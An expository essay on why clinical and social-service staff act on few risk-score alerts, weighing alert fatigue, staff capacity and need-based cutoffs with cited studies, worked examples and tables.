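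Most of the 24 respondents wanted alerts turned off to reduce the overload, but they disagreed about which ones. Only 13 people supported turning off even the most popular candidate across the hospital. Their reasons were that they knew an alert well, that the danger wasn't serious, or that they already monitored patients for it. Doctors differed in what they knew about drugs, and departments differed in what they routinely monitored, so an alert that was useless to one doctor could still inform another. The researchers also doubted that some of the reasons were safe.

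The Dutch respondents were deciding whether anyone should see the alerts at all. An American panel agreed more easily on a milder step, which was to show some alerts without interrupting the doctor. *Study: Many EHR drug alerts need not be intrusive*, from Fierce Healthcare, reports that the panel reviewed the 49 most frequent interaction alerts at an academic medical centre and judged that about two-thirds could be shown this way.

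### What junior doctors find useless

The 20 Australian junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* rarely blamed the number of alerts alone. The number bothered them when alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when several arrived at once. The complaint about simultaneous alerts also fits the fatigue view, and some doctors who usually coped said they struggled on busy shifts.

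Good advice was useless when it came at the wrong time. One doctor described opening a patient's record for a specific purpose and seeing a prompt to update the resuscitation plan, which was not a priority at that moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives a similar example, in which doctors see an alert about a patient's home medicines if they open the task before the pharmacist has finished with it.

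Doctors also cared whether an alert was their responsibility. One was grateful for alerts about discharge medicines because the legal responsibility was theirs alone. Alerts of this kind often caused no fatigue, even when doctors frequently disregarded them. An alert sent to a whole team got less attention because each doctor could leave it to somebody else. Doctors entering a prescription on a senior colleague's orders tended to click through the alerts.

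The information view best fits the participants who felt no fatigue because they had stopped relying on poor alerts. They had little trust in the alerts and seldom responded to them. Other doctors dismissed alerts quickly but still found them useful, because a glance was enough to prompt a thought. Software would log the same override for both groups. A few doctors became suspicious of alerts in general after seeing many irrelevant ones.

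### The rare alert that matters

One objection to this view is that staff dismiss alerts by habit, without weighing each one. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* argues that repeated false alarms make overriding automatic, so clinicians also overlook true alerts that could prevent harm. Some of the Australian doctors connected alert fatigue with cases they had seen in which patients missed doses or were prescribed drugs they were allergic to.

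By the break-even rule, the habit of dismissing alerts unread can lead doctors to miss ones worth acting on. Suppose a doctor gets 100 alerts, of which ten have a 60% chance of being right and 90 have a 2% chance. On average, about 8% are right. If the break-even probability is 25%, a doctor who treats them all alike should dismiss them all. If she reads them, she can find the ten good ones and gain 14 units by acting on them (6 × 4, minus 10). Reading is worthwhile if the effort is equivalent to a tenth of a unit per alert, or ten units in total. At a fifth of a unit per alert, the effort comes to 20 units, which is more than she gains, so she would do better not to read them. Shorter alerts could therefore make reading worthwhile, even with the same model and the same number of alerts. One of the Australian doctors paid most attention to alerts of about ten words.

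The habit of dismissing alerts is also hard to break, because a doctor who no longer reads them won't notice when they improve. Some of the Australian doctors started paying attention again after making a mistake or changing roles, but said they tended to slip back into the old habit. A hospital that replaces a poor model with a better one may therefore see little change in its response rate at first.

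In one emergency department, an early sepsis alert produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes how the team chose a cutoff for the replacement alert that was meant to avoid a repeat. The new alert caught 76% of cases, just short of the team's 80% target. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much more often clinicians responded to the remaining alerts.

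## The view that staff time, not belief, limits action

According to the staff-time view, risk scores mostly go unused because staff lack the time to act on them or because the service has nothing to offer the people flagged. A nurse can check her list every morning, believe every score on it, and still not get to most of the people by the end of the month. On this view, a service with a response rate of 20% should review its rota before its model, and should set the cutoff based on how many people staff can take on.

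The case for this view is strongest in outreach, where each person on a call list may need several phone calls, a long conversation and a place in a clinic. A doctor, by comparison, can often act on a pop-up in a few clicks. Staff time also tends to be short before risk scores are introduced. Liu, Raji and colleagues note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) that social services are often under-resourced and that caseworkers use scoring tools to allocate the resources they have. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Ensure that Healthcare AI is Useful?* (2022), Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, similarly argues that a good model that triggers a good intervention is useless if the hospital can't deliver the intervention, which might take 21 steps, three people and seven handovers in 48 hours.

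### How many people a team can take on

The cap starts from hours. If a team has H hours a month for outreach and each completed case takes T hours, then

completed cases per month = H / T.

T has to include the time staff spend failing to reach people. Suppose each attempt takes a hours and succeeds with probability r, and each person reached then needs h hours of work. Staff make 1 / r attempts, on average, for each person they reach, so

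T = h + a / r.

Suppose a team has 100 hours a month, each call attempt takes 10 minutes, half of attempts succeed, and each person reached needs an hour. Each completed case then takes T = 60 + 20 = 80 minutes, so the team can complete 75 cases a month. The list has to be longer than 75 because some people never answer. If callers try everyone up to twice, they reach three-quarters of them, so the right cap is 100 names.

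With a third attempt they would reach 87.5% of people but work through only about 86 names, and they would still complete 75 cases. The number of attempts mainly affects who gets help, since more attempts per person mean reaching more of the hard-to-reach people near the top of the list and fewer of the people further down who would pick up. In practice, someone who has missed two calls is probably less likely than average to answer a third, so extra attempts also reduce the number of completed cases somewhat.

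The cap depends heavily on these inputs. If only a quarter of attempts succeed, the same team completes 60 cases. If instead every person reached needs an hour of follow-up in each of the next two months, T rises to 3 hours 20 minutes, and the team can take on only 30 new people a month. Chan and colleagues include such continuing work in their model of a sepsis alert that NewYork-Presbyterian, an American hospital system, was considering. A physician assistant would check newly flagged patients and monitor those already in treatment, and a single limit per shift would cover both. If the assistant put existing patients first, even fewer new alerts would get a response than the model predicts.

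Appointments may run out before staff hours do. If half of the people reached want an appointment and the clinic has 20 free each month, 40 completed cases are enough to fill them, and completing that many takes a list of about 53 names. A list of 100 would use all the team's hours and leave 17 or 18 people a month without the appointment they want. The hospital that could help only about a quarter of the patients its readmission model flagged had this kind of problem.

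### What happens to the other 400 names

Suppose a system flags 500 new people each month, staff call 100, and names stay on the list until someone calls. The backlog is 400 after one month, 1,200 after three and 4,800 after a year. If staff call the oldest names first, a person who joins the list after three months waits a year for a call. If the score estimates risk over the next year, as it does in Johnson County, the period it covers has ended by then.

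A score can become outdated well before that. In the earlier example of 10,000 clients, 40 of the 100 people with the highest scores will have the event. If the events are spread evenly over a year, a three-month delay in calling means ten of them happen before the call. Other people's risk changes as they start treatment, lose a job or move house, and the old score doesn't reflect it.

A service can avoid the backlog by rescoring everyone each month and discarding the old list, but its staff still can't make any more calls. If people's risk changes slowly, callers who start at the top will phone the same 100 people again unless the service leaves out those it has recently called. With that rule, the team would reach everyone on a fixed list of 500 in five months. *Beyond predictive metrics* uses the rule in a small example, in which a provider sees the two eligible patients with the highest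 risk each day and cannot select the same patient twice.

### How front-line workers ration their time

When staff can't finish a list and nobody tells them which names to leave, they decide for themselves. The political scientist Michael Lipsky described this kind of rationing in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which covers teachers, police officers, social workers and others who deal directly with the public and have some freedom in how they treat each case. He argued that they rarely have enough time for everyone entitled to their help, and that the shortage persists because demand tends to grow when a service improves. They cope by making people wait, telling them less about what is available, and following routines that make the work manageable. They may also favour clients who are likely to do well, which Lipsky called creaming. In his account, these habits effectively become the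 policy that the public experiences.

A caller with 500 names may start with people she knows, people whose phone numbers work or people she expects to say yes. Each is a reasonable choice, but the people at highest risk may be the hardest to find. In Johnson County, a caller who preferred familiar clients would have passed over most of the top 100, since few of them were in touch with the mental health centre.

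Such choices can cancel the benefit of the ranking. If callers favour easy calls and include only five people from the top 100, about 16 of their 100 calls go to people who will have the event, compared with 20 if they picked names at random.

Staff who choose informally whom to call can also improve on the model's ranking. A caseworker may know that a client has just moved in with his sister or is already getting help from another agency, when neither fact is in the model's records. A cap that delivers only the top 100 names keeps staff from favouring easy calls, but they also can't use what they know about the other 400.

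### Putting capacity into the calculation

Researchers have several ways of including limited capacity when they judge a model. *Partial VOROS* (2025) writes the limit as

true positives + false positives ≤ κ,

where κ is the largest number of alerts that staff can handle. The left-hand side is everyone the model flags, rightly or wrongly. Suppose that κ is 100 and that 200 of 10,000 clients will have the event. A model that wrongly flags just 1% of the other 9,800 fills 98 of the 100 places with false alarms. The formula treats people without an alert as taking no extra staff time, so a team with a continuing caseload would have to subtract that work from κ first.

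Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, use net benefit, which weighs the good of acting on correct flags against the harm of acting on wrong ones. They use the term "realised net benefit" for the part a service can obtain with its actual resources. In one example, a hypothetical model guides admissions to an intensive care unit with only three free beds, and the shortage reduces the benefit. The hospital can recover some of the loss by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk, but each false positive then does more harm.

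The example of 10,000 clients shows how this kind of calculation works. Suppose that each call costs one unit of effort and that calling someone who will have the event brings ten units of benefit, so that all 500 flagged people are worth calling. Then

realised gain = 10 × calls to people who will have the event − all calls.

| Whom the team calls | Calls | Calls to people who will have the event | Realised gain |
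|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 flagged people | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| The 100 with the highest scores | 100 | 40 | 300 |
| 100 of the 500 at random | 100 | 20 | 100 |

The service loses 200 units because it is short of staff and another 200 because staff choose at random whom to call. A cap of 100 names prevents only the second loss. If a correct call brings only four units, 100 random calls lose 20 units, so the service would do better to make no calls than to let staff choose at random.

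Limited staff time also changes where the cutoff should go. With unlimited staff, the service would call everyone above the break-even probability. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) describes how a service short of resources could instead choose the higher cutoff that brings the most net benefit within its capacity. Extra places for one group of patients then leave fewer for another, a conflict that unlimited staffing would avoid.

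Limited capacity can also make a more accurate model useless. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that more accurate predictions have value only if they change who gets the resource. If a new model improves only the order of names 101 to 500, a team that calls the first 100 will make the same calls as before.

### Simulating the service before it opens

These calculations treat every month alike. A simulation follows invented or resampled patients through the service day by day, so it can include busy days, refusals and patients who leave before staff reach them.

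Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, simulated a service at Stanford Hospital for advance care planning, in which clinicians talk with seriously ill patients about the care they would want. A model would flag newly admitted patients at high risk of dying within a year, and the general medicine team would offer them the conversation. Advance care planning suits a study of limited staff capacity because staff often lack the time for it and aren't sure whose job it is, as Arioz, Allsop and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial intelligence-based approaches for advance care planning*.

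Using costs from an earlier trial of palliative care consultations, the researchers estimated that a conversation with a suitable patient saves $8,472 in later health spending. They put the cost of a conversation with an unsuitable patient at $3,324. An experienced palliative care nurse then reviewed patients' records without seeing the model's scores and judged about 29% of the 178 patients in the analysis suitable.

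Next they simulated 5,000 days. For each day the program drew a realistic number of admissions, 9.4 on average, picked that many patients from the 178, and compared the model's flags with the nurse's judgements. If there were more correctly flagged patients than the team could see that day, the program counted the extra ones as missed. The value of a day, compared with holding no conversations, was

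8,472 × suitable patients seen − 3,324 × unsuitable patients flagged.

Suppose the model flags four patients one day and three are suitable. If the team can see them all, the day is worth 3 × 8,472 − 3,324 = $22,092. If it has time for only one suitable patient, the same four flags are worth $5,148. The researchers averaged the results over all the simulated days for every cutoff and kept the best cutoff. They compared its average with a best case in which every correct flag led to a conversation.

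| Limit on the service | Share of best-case benefit |
|---|---|
| One conversation a day | just under 50% |
| 30% of suitable patients rule out a conversation for non-clinical reasons | just under 75% |
| Conversations take two days to complete, on average | about 75% |
| Conversations take four days to complete, on average | 62.5% |
| Three conversations a day, 10% ruled out and two days to complete | about 66% |
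| The same, but staff reach half of the missed patients after discharge | 76% |

Delay mattered because 57% of hospital stays lasted three days or less, so many patients went home before staff had finished. At every starting capacity, an outpatient service that reached half of the missed patients brought more benefit than one extra conversation a day on the ward. Shah told Stanford HAI that without the study, the hospital might simply have added inpatient capacity. The hospital medicine team later used a 12-month mortality model for these conversations, according to *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*.

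The main simulation understates the workload because it limits only conversations with suitable patients, as if those with unsuitable patients took no time. When Jung and colleagues counted every flagged patient toward the limit, a capacity of three patients a day fell well short of what the most beneficial cutoff would require. They also acknowledge that health spending is a convenient stand-in for whether patients get the care they want, which is what matters.

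APLUS is a software library for building simulations of this kind. Its *Tutorial (PAD)* applies the library to peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs that doctors often miss. The tutorial describes two possible services. In one, a team of nurses reviews all of the day's scores together and follows up either the patients with the highest scores or a random selection of those above a cutoff. The random selection is a fair approximation of staff choosing informally from a long list. In the other service, the doctor sees an alert during the patient's visit.

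In the tutorial's example settings for the alert, doctors read 80% of alerts and order a test for 95% of the patients concerned, and 80% of patients referred to a specialist follow up, so only about 61% of flagged patients who need the specialist join her queue. She sees two patients a day, three days a week, or about 26 in the 30 days before patients give up waiting. More referrals than that only lengthen the queue. Researchers still use the method. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome* sets out plans to run APLUS on a model for a connective tissue disorder before anyone commits significant resources to introducing the model.

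Timing can matter as much as accuracy when staff see only a few people a day. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compares models that predict whether surgical patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Some can make a prediction as soon as surgery ends, and others only on the day of discharge. An early prediction gives the provider more days to see the patient, so it may prevent more readmissions than a somewhat more accurate one made on the day of discharge.

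A hospital can use this work to estimate how much benefit it would lose to a shortage of staff time, but not to determine whether that shortage is why its staff leave scores unused. The APLUS tutorial models doctors as ignoring alerts at random, with the same probability however many they get. If the fatigue view is right, that probability should change with the number of alerts, whereas under the information view doctors should ignore wrong alerts more often than correct ones.

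### Whether staff stop opening a list they can't finish

On the staff-time view, an overlong list could also lead staff to stop using even an accurate model. Of the 400 people left uncalled in the example, 60 will have the event, and the caller may hear about some of them. The model flagged those people correctly, but she had no time to call them. After a few months of this, she may stop opening the list because it is discouraging or because she already has more work than she can do.

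That would be a fall in response, but she could still believe the scores. She might even avoid the list because she thinks the model is excellent. Or she might decide that a score she can't act on isn't worth having, and trust the next one less.

The evidence that unmet demand has either effect is thin. The closest evidence comes from wards with wearable monitors, some of which switched alarms off because nurses could not keep up. But those alarms were often wrong as well as numerous, and switching them off does not show what the nurses believed. In social services, Liu and colleagues cite a large pilot in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended a job programme for each client. The caseworkers largely ignored it. Lack of time does not obviously explain this, since choosing a programme was presumably already part of their job. Liu and colleagues point out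 elsewhere that front-line staff may ignore a system if they disagree with its goals, which is a matter of belief.

There is also evidence against the view's main claim, at least for alerts during consultations. In the clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied, clinicians' workload did not predict whether they accepted reminders.

Time and belief are hard to separate because people find time for work they think matters. A caseworker who considers a list useless may honestly say that she was too busy to use it. Interviews that ask staff why they made no calls will therefore tend to overstate the shortage of time. A better test would give some teams extra hours for calls without changing the model or the list. If those teams make more calls, they were short of time, and if they spend the hours on other work, they probably had another reason for not using the list. To learn about trust, the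 service could give some teams 500 names a month and others the top 100 from the same model, and ask both groups at the start and six months later how much they believe the scores.

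## The view that need, not staffing, should set the cutoff

When staffing sets the cutoff, a team with time for 100 calls a month will call 100 people whether 50 or 5,000 would benefit. People who think need should set the cutoff argue that the service should first work out how high someone's risk must be for a call to be worthwhile, then count the people above that level, and then decide how many callers it needs. A service that sets the cutoff to fit its staffing can't use it to tell whether it has enough staff.

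### A cutoff based on harm and benefit

Decision analysts set the cutoff by asking what level of risk would justify acting. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use the example of prostate biopsy. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer has a threshold probability of 10%. That is odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. A patient with young children may want a lower threshold, and an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures may want a higher one, but the threshold does not depend on how many urologists are on duty.

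*Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the usual formula for net benefit, in which n is the number of people and t is the threshold probability:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

For the same 10,000 clients, if the benefit of a correct call is ten times the cost of making it, the break-even probability is 10%. A correct call gains nine units after its cost and a wrong one loses one unit, so each false positive cancels one-ninth of the gain from a true positive. The last column omits the division by n to keep the numbers readable.

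| Whom the service calls | True positives | False positives | Net benefit, in true positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 100 | 40 | 60 | 33.3 |
| The top 500 | 100 | 400 | 55.6 |
| All 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 | −888.9 |

A cap of 100 names leaves out the next 400 people, 60 of whom will have the event. Their average risk is 15%, which is above break-even, so they are worth calling. Calling them is worth as much as finding 22 more people who will have the event without making any wasted calls.

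This conclusion depends on how much a call helps. The 400 are worth calling only if the benefit is more than about 6.7 times the cost (1 / 0.15). Vickers and colleagues illustrate this dependence with a drug that causes serious side effects in 1% of patients. If a heart attack is as bad as a side effect and the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, patients should take it only if their risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. By the same reasoning, a service that makes its calls more effective should call more people, even if its model and staffing stay the same.

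Supporters of the staff-time view can reply that when hours are short, each call takes time the caller could have spent on other work. That raises the break-even probability, perhaps above 15%. The reply works for this month's calls, because managers can't hire and train another caller that quickly. It works less well for next year's budget, when they can compare the benefit of more calls with another salary.

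### Equal risk, different treatment

In 2016, NHS England paid family doctors to look after patients at high risk of an emergency admission. Its *Enhanced service specification* (2016) required each participating practice to keep a register of at least 2% of its adult patients. Patients on the register got a care plan, a named doctor and a same-day phone consultation for urgent queries. The minimum depended only on the number of adult patients, so a practice with many frail patients had the same minimum as a practice of equal size with few.

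Suppose two practices each have 5,000 adults and register the minimum of 2%, or 100 people. In the first, 250 adults have a risk above 20%, and in the second only 50 do. The first practice leaves out 150 people above 20%, while half the people on the second practice's register are below 20%. Because the 2% was a minimum, the first practice could have registered more people, but it would have had to find the time to look after them.

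Other programmes also use local percentages. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) describes the American veterans' suicide-prevention list, which takes the top 0.1% of risk scores at each of 141 facilities. The same score can therefore put a patient on the list at one facility but not at another.

*Targeting patients for multimorbid care management interventions* describes vertical equity as giving greater resources to people with greater needs. A cutoff set as a percentage of the local population violates this principle whenever someone in a healthy district gets help that a higher-risk person elsewhere doesn't.

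A fixed count causes the same problem over time. Someone with a 20% risk might rank 90th in April and 130th in May, because 40 people at higher risk have just left hospital. If the list holds 100 names, that person drops off it in May even though their own risk is the same.

Travel costs can also determine who gets help. Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, model door-to-door visits to tenants at risk of eviction, in which going to another neighbourhood costs more than going next door. Under one policy, canvassers start in the neighbourhood with the largest number of high-risk properties, visit all of those, and move to the next until the money runs out. A high-risk household in an otherwise secure neighbourhood may never get a visit. Under another policy, canvassers visit the highest-risk properties wherever these are, and spend more of the budget on travel. Mashiat and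 colleagues note that fairness rules or regulations may require this second policy.

A single national cutoff would not remove the differences between sites in practice unless staff were allocated according to risk. The first practice above would have 250 names on its list, and if it had no more nurses than the second, it would have to ration the nurses' time. The same score would also need to indicate the same risk at every site. In the intensive care example earlier, flagging the top tenth of patients gave a precision of 55% in one database and 32% in another, so a shared cutoff could still treat people at equal risk unequally.

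### Mistaking absence from the list for safety

Another worry is that staff will relax about people who aren't on the list. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested something similar with prescribing software in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's medication list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. For some patients, the software warned about the dangerous drug. For others, it had no alerts, and the students knew this. For the rest, it warned about a safe drug instead of the dangerous one.

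| What the software did | Share of scenarios in which students missed the dangerous drug |
|---|---|
| Warned about the dangerous drug | 8% |
| Had no alerts | 49% |
| Failed to warn about the dangerous drug | 78% |

Students did much worse when the software failed to warn them than when they had no alerts at all, even though the researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and to check the drug reference. Longer cases and interruptions made no significant difference, so overload is not an obvious explanation.

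The experiment doesn't fully isolate false reassurance. Every missing alert came with a false alarm, so some students may have dealt with the false alarm and assumed they had found the patient's only problem. The experiment also recorded what students did, not what they believed, so they may have trusted the software or just avoided the effort of checking.

Experienced staff might do better, but probably not perfectly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists in which the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% when the software suggested a wrong category. However, those radiologists were following bad advice, which is different from failing to notice that advice is missing.

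A client's absence from a capped list is less reassuring than the absence of a prescribing alert. Prescribing software that gives no warning has checked the drug and found nothing, whereas a name missing from a top-100 list means only that 100 other people scored higher. In the example, the 9,900 people not on the list have 160 of the 200 events, so their average risk is 1.6%, only slightly below the 2% for all clients. For the 400 just below the cutoff, it is 15%. The problem is greater with rarer events. On the veterans' list, the top 0.1% accounted for about 3.4 of 179 suicides a month, according to *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*.

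Some clinicians do question a missing flag. For *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 clinicians and 10 administrators in three American health systems. Clinicians particularly wanted to know how the model worked after it failed to flag patients they had expected it to flag. But they were already worried about those patients. False reassurance would do more harm to patients nobody was worried about, and interviews are unlikely to reveal those cases.

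### What managers don't see

Managers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a short list. If the team calls all 100 people on its list, the response rate is 100%, but that figure doesn't count the 400 people left off the list.

HealthPartners, one of the health systems in the interviews, shows how this can happen. Each week its case managers got the names of people in the top 2.5% of suicide risk, including some who had never joined the voluntary case management programme. Case managers struggled to reach those people by phone, so leaders restricted the outreach to people who had been active in the programme in the previous two years. Yarborough and colleagues report that the completion figures for risk assessments improved but that the programme reached fewer people. The change may have been sensible, since unanswered calls take up time, but someone who looked only at the completion figures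 could easily have missed the people the programme had dropped.

### Which groups a short list misses

A short list can also miss people in one group more often than people in another. Rodolfa and colleagues report that, among people in Johnson County who later returned to jail, white people were 50% more likely than non-white people to have been on the model's list. The list was used to offer help, so being left off it was a disadvantage.

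Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, explain how to close this gap without making the list longer. They give each group its own cutoff, chosen so that sensitivity is equal across groups and the total still fits the team's capacity, which in this study was 500 people every four months.

They start with people from an earlier period, whose outcomes they already know. Within each group they rank people by score, and for each person they calculate the share of the group's eventual returners who rank at or above that person. They then merge the groups, sort everyone by that share from lowest to highest, and take the first 500. The number of people from each group among those 500 is the number of places that group should have. For the next period, whose outcomes nobody knows yet, they fill those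 places with the highest scorers in each group.

In an invented example, two groups, A and B, each include 100 people who will return to jail, and the list has 100 places. With a single cutoff, 60 places go to A and 40 to B.

| | Places for A | Returners found in A | Places for B | Returners found in B | Precision of the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 60 | 36 | 40 | 24 | 60% |
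| Separate cutoffs | 48 | 30 | 52 | 30 | 60% |

At first, the list includes 36% of the people in group A who will return to jail and 24% of those in group B. A's rate is 50% higher, as in Johnson County. The service then moves 12 places from A to B. If half of the people removed from A and half of those added from B will return to jail, A loses six correct flags and B gains six. Sensitivity is now 30% in both groups, and the list's precision hasn't changed.

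If only a quarter of the people just below B's cutoff would return, the service would have to move 16 places to equalise sensitivity. It would then find 28 returners in each group, and precision would fall to 56%. Equalising sensitivity therefore lowers precision only slightly when people near the cutoff are about equally likely to have the event in both groups.

That seems to have been the case in Johnson County. Before the correction, the models' sensitivity was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, and afterwards it was about equal. Precision did not change detectably (p = 0.84). The results were less consistent for Hispanic people, who made up only about 11% of each cohort. The researchers got similar results for housing inspections in San Jose, school dropout in El Salvador and an American website where teachers raise money for classroom supplies. Precision changed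 by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

These results weaken the argument that caps are unfair, because a service can keep its cap and still close the gap. They also raise a problem for the view that need should set the cutoff. A service that lowers a single cutoff to reach more people relies more on the middle of the ranking, where the Johnson County model was less accurate for Black people than for white and Hispanic people. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani suspect that equalising sensitivity would reduce precision more on longer lists, although they found no such loss at any list length they tried.

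Separate cutoffs also conflict with the principle behind the earlier objection to local percentages, that people at equal risk should get equal treatment. In the example, some people in group A lose their places to people in group B with lower scores. A service has to choose between treating people with equal scores alike and giving everyone who will have the event the same chance of help, whatever their group. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani argue for equal sensitivity in programmes that offer help. They expect wrong flags to matter more in punitive settings, such as decisions to refuse bail.

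### Capping the list and counting the rest

The main reply to the need view is that removing the cap doesn't give staff more time. Staff with 500 names and time for 100 calls will still ration their calls, in the informal ways Lipsky described. A cap at least makes the rationing visible, so others can object to it.

This reply is right about what callers should receive, but it doesn't address the complaint that managers can't see the shortage. A service can meet both concerns with two cutoffs. Staff capacity sets how many names callers get, and the break-even probability sets how many people the service counts as worth calling. Managers then get a regular report on everyone who was worth calling but didn't make the callers' list.

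In the example, the report would show that 400 people above the 10% break-even point got no call. If the scores are accurate, they add up to 60 expected events among those people. The team in the earlier example needed about an hour per name, so calling them all would take another 400 hours. Breaking the figures down by site and group would show whether a local percentage or a single cutoff was leaving some people out more than others. Singh and colleagues point out that a service can calculate its realised net benefit before a model guides any care, so managers could see a first estimate of the shortfall before they agree to the cap.

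Calls would have prevented only some of the 60 events. If a call prevents one event in ten, the staff shortage accounts for about six of them, and a manager deciding whether to hire needs that smaller number. The report should also count each person only once, because the same 400 people could otherwise appear as 4,800 by the end of the year.

Some organisations may not want such a record. The clinicians Yarborough and colleagues interviewed worried about personal liability and wanted clear procedures for patients they couldn't reach. Managers might have similar worries about a document showing that the service knew of 400 people at risk and called none of them. Managers could also shrink the reported number by raising the break-even probability, so the service should set that probability before counting anyone.

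## Does volume lower response when alerts are equally useful?

Suppose a hospital halves the number of alerts its doctors see, and the remaining alerts are as useful, on average, as before. Under the fatigue view, doctors would act on a larger share of them, while under the information view the share would stay the same. Hospitals rarely make a change like this, because they usually remove their worst alerts first. So researchers have mostly had to compare clinicians who see many alerts with those who see few, and adjust for other differences.

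### More reminders, a smaller share accepted

Ancker and colleagues tested the two proposed mechanisms of fatigue, overload and desensitisation, using records from January 2010 to June 2013 at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The 112 primary care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them.

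The researchers calculated the share of reminders each clinician accepted and looked for factors associated with it. After adjustment for the other factors, acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. The fall is relative, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit. Without adjustment, clinicians who got more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 16% of them, compared with 27% for the rest.

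About a quarter of reminders were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% fall in acceptance. The researchers could not read a million alerts to judge their usefulness, so they used repeats as a stand-in for alerts that tell clinicians little. The effect of volume remained after adjustment for repeats, which is some evidence that differences in usefulness don't fully explain it. But the adjustment is imperfect, because new reminders can also differ greatly in usefulness.

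The amount of work made no difference, whether the researchers counted patients or visits per year. This is weaker evidence against the staff-time view than it might seem, because yearly totals partly measure how many days a clinician works. Someone who works two very busy days a week may have fewer visits a year than a full-time colleague with a comfortable schedule. The records also did not cover time pressure or interruptions.

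The researchers looked for desensitisation by following six newly launched reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and the researchers suspect that patients who came in later had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for about six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern. Six reminders is a small sample, and clinicians who already saw thousands of reminders a year may have been too desensitised for their response to fall much further.

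### Why a comparison between clinicians doesn't prove cause

Clinicians who see more reminders differ in other ways from those who see fewer. Patients with several illnesses trigger more reminders, and their illnesses take up more of the visit, leaving less time for a vaccine. The researchers adjusted for the number of illnesses in each clinician's billing records, but that is a rough measure of how demanding a visit is.

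Low acceptance could also cause high volume. If a reminder about an overdue vaccine comes back at every visit until someone gives the vaccine, a clinician who ignores reminders will see more of them, including more repeats, than one who acts on them. The figures for repeats are consistent with this. When clinicians had overridden the first reminder for a patient, they overrode 88% of the repeats, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first.

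Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, with acceptance nearly doubling for each extra drug alert. If the number of alerts alone wore clinicians down, more drug alerts should have lowered acceptance. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured difference between clinicians, such as some having more patients on many medicines. A difference large enough to produce this result could also explain some of the 30% fall, so all the other results should be read with caution.

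The 30% figure looks different as a count of actions. For example, a clinician might get three reminders per visit and accept 20% of them, with the same 30% change applying for each reminder added or removed.

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.56 |

The share of reminders accepted halves between the top and bottom rows, but the number accepted per visit barely changes. We would see this pattern if clinicians had time for about one extra task every other visit, however many reminders they saw. Limited staff time therefore explains the main result about as well as fatigue does, even though yearly workload made no difference.

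The drug alerts provide little evidence either way because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them. That rate could hardly fall further, so even a strong effect of volume would be hard to detect. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert, but they still accepted only 0.9%, compared with 0.2% for doctors.

### One alert, before and after the others doubled

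A better test would follow one unchanged alert while the number of other alerts rises. Something close to this happened at UCLA Health, a Californian health system, where a passive alert appeared whenever a patient's questionnaire suggested at least mild depression. In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) analysed 55,649 visits with this alert, across 418 physicians and 41 months.

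At first, physicians responded to 50% to 60% of depression alerts, with little change from month to month. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts in the same visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. Response to depression alerts then fell gradually over many months. The decline began before a major software upgrade in November 2019 and the pandemic closures of March 2020.

The researchers also counted how many non-medication alerts each physician had seen in the previous 90 days. They divided visits into four groups of about equal size by that count.

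| Alerts the physician saw in the previous 90 days | Odds of responding, compared with the lowest group |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 1 |
| 125–333 | 1.12 |
| 334–720 | 0.71 |
| More than 720 | 0.38 |

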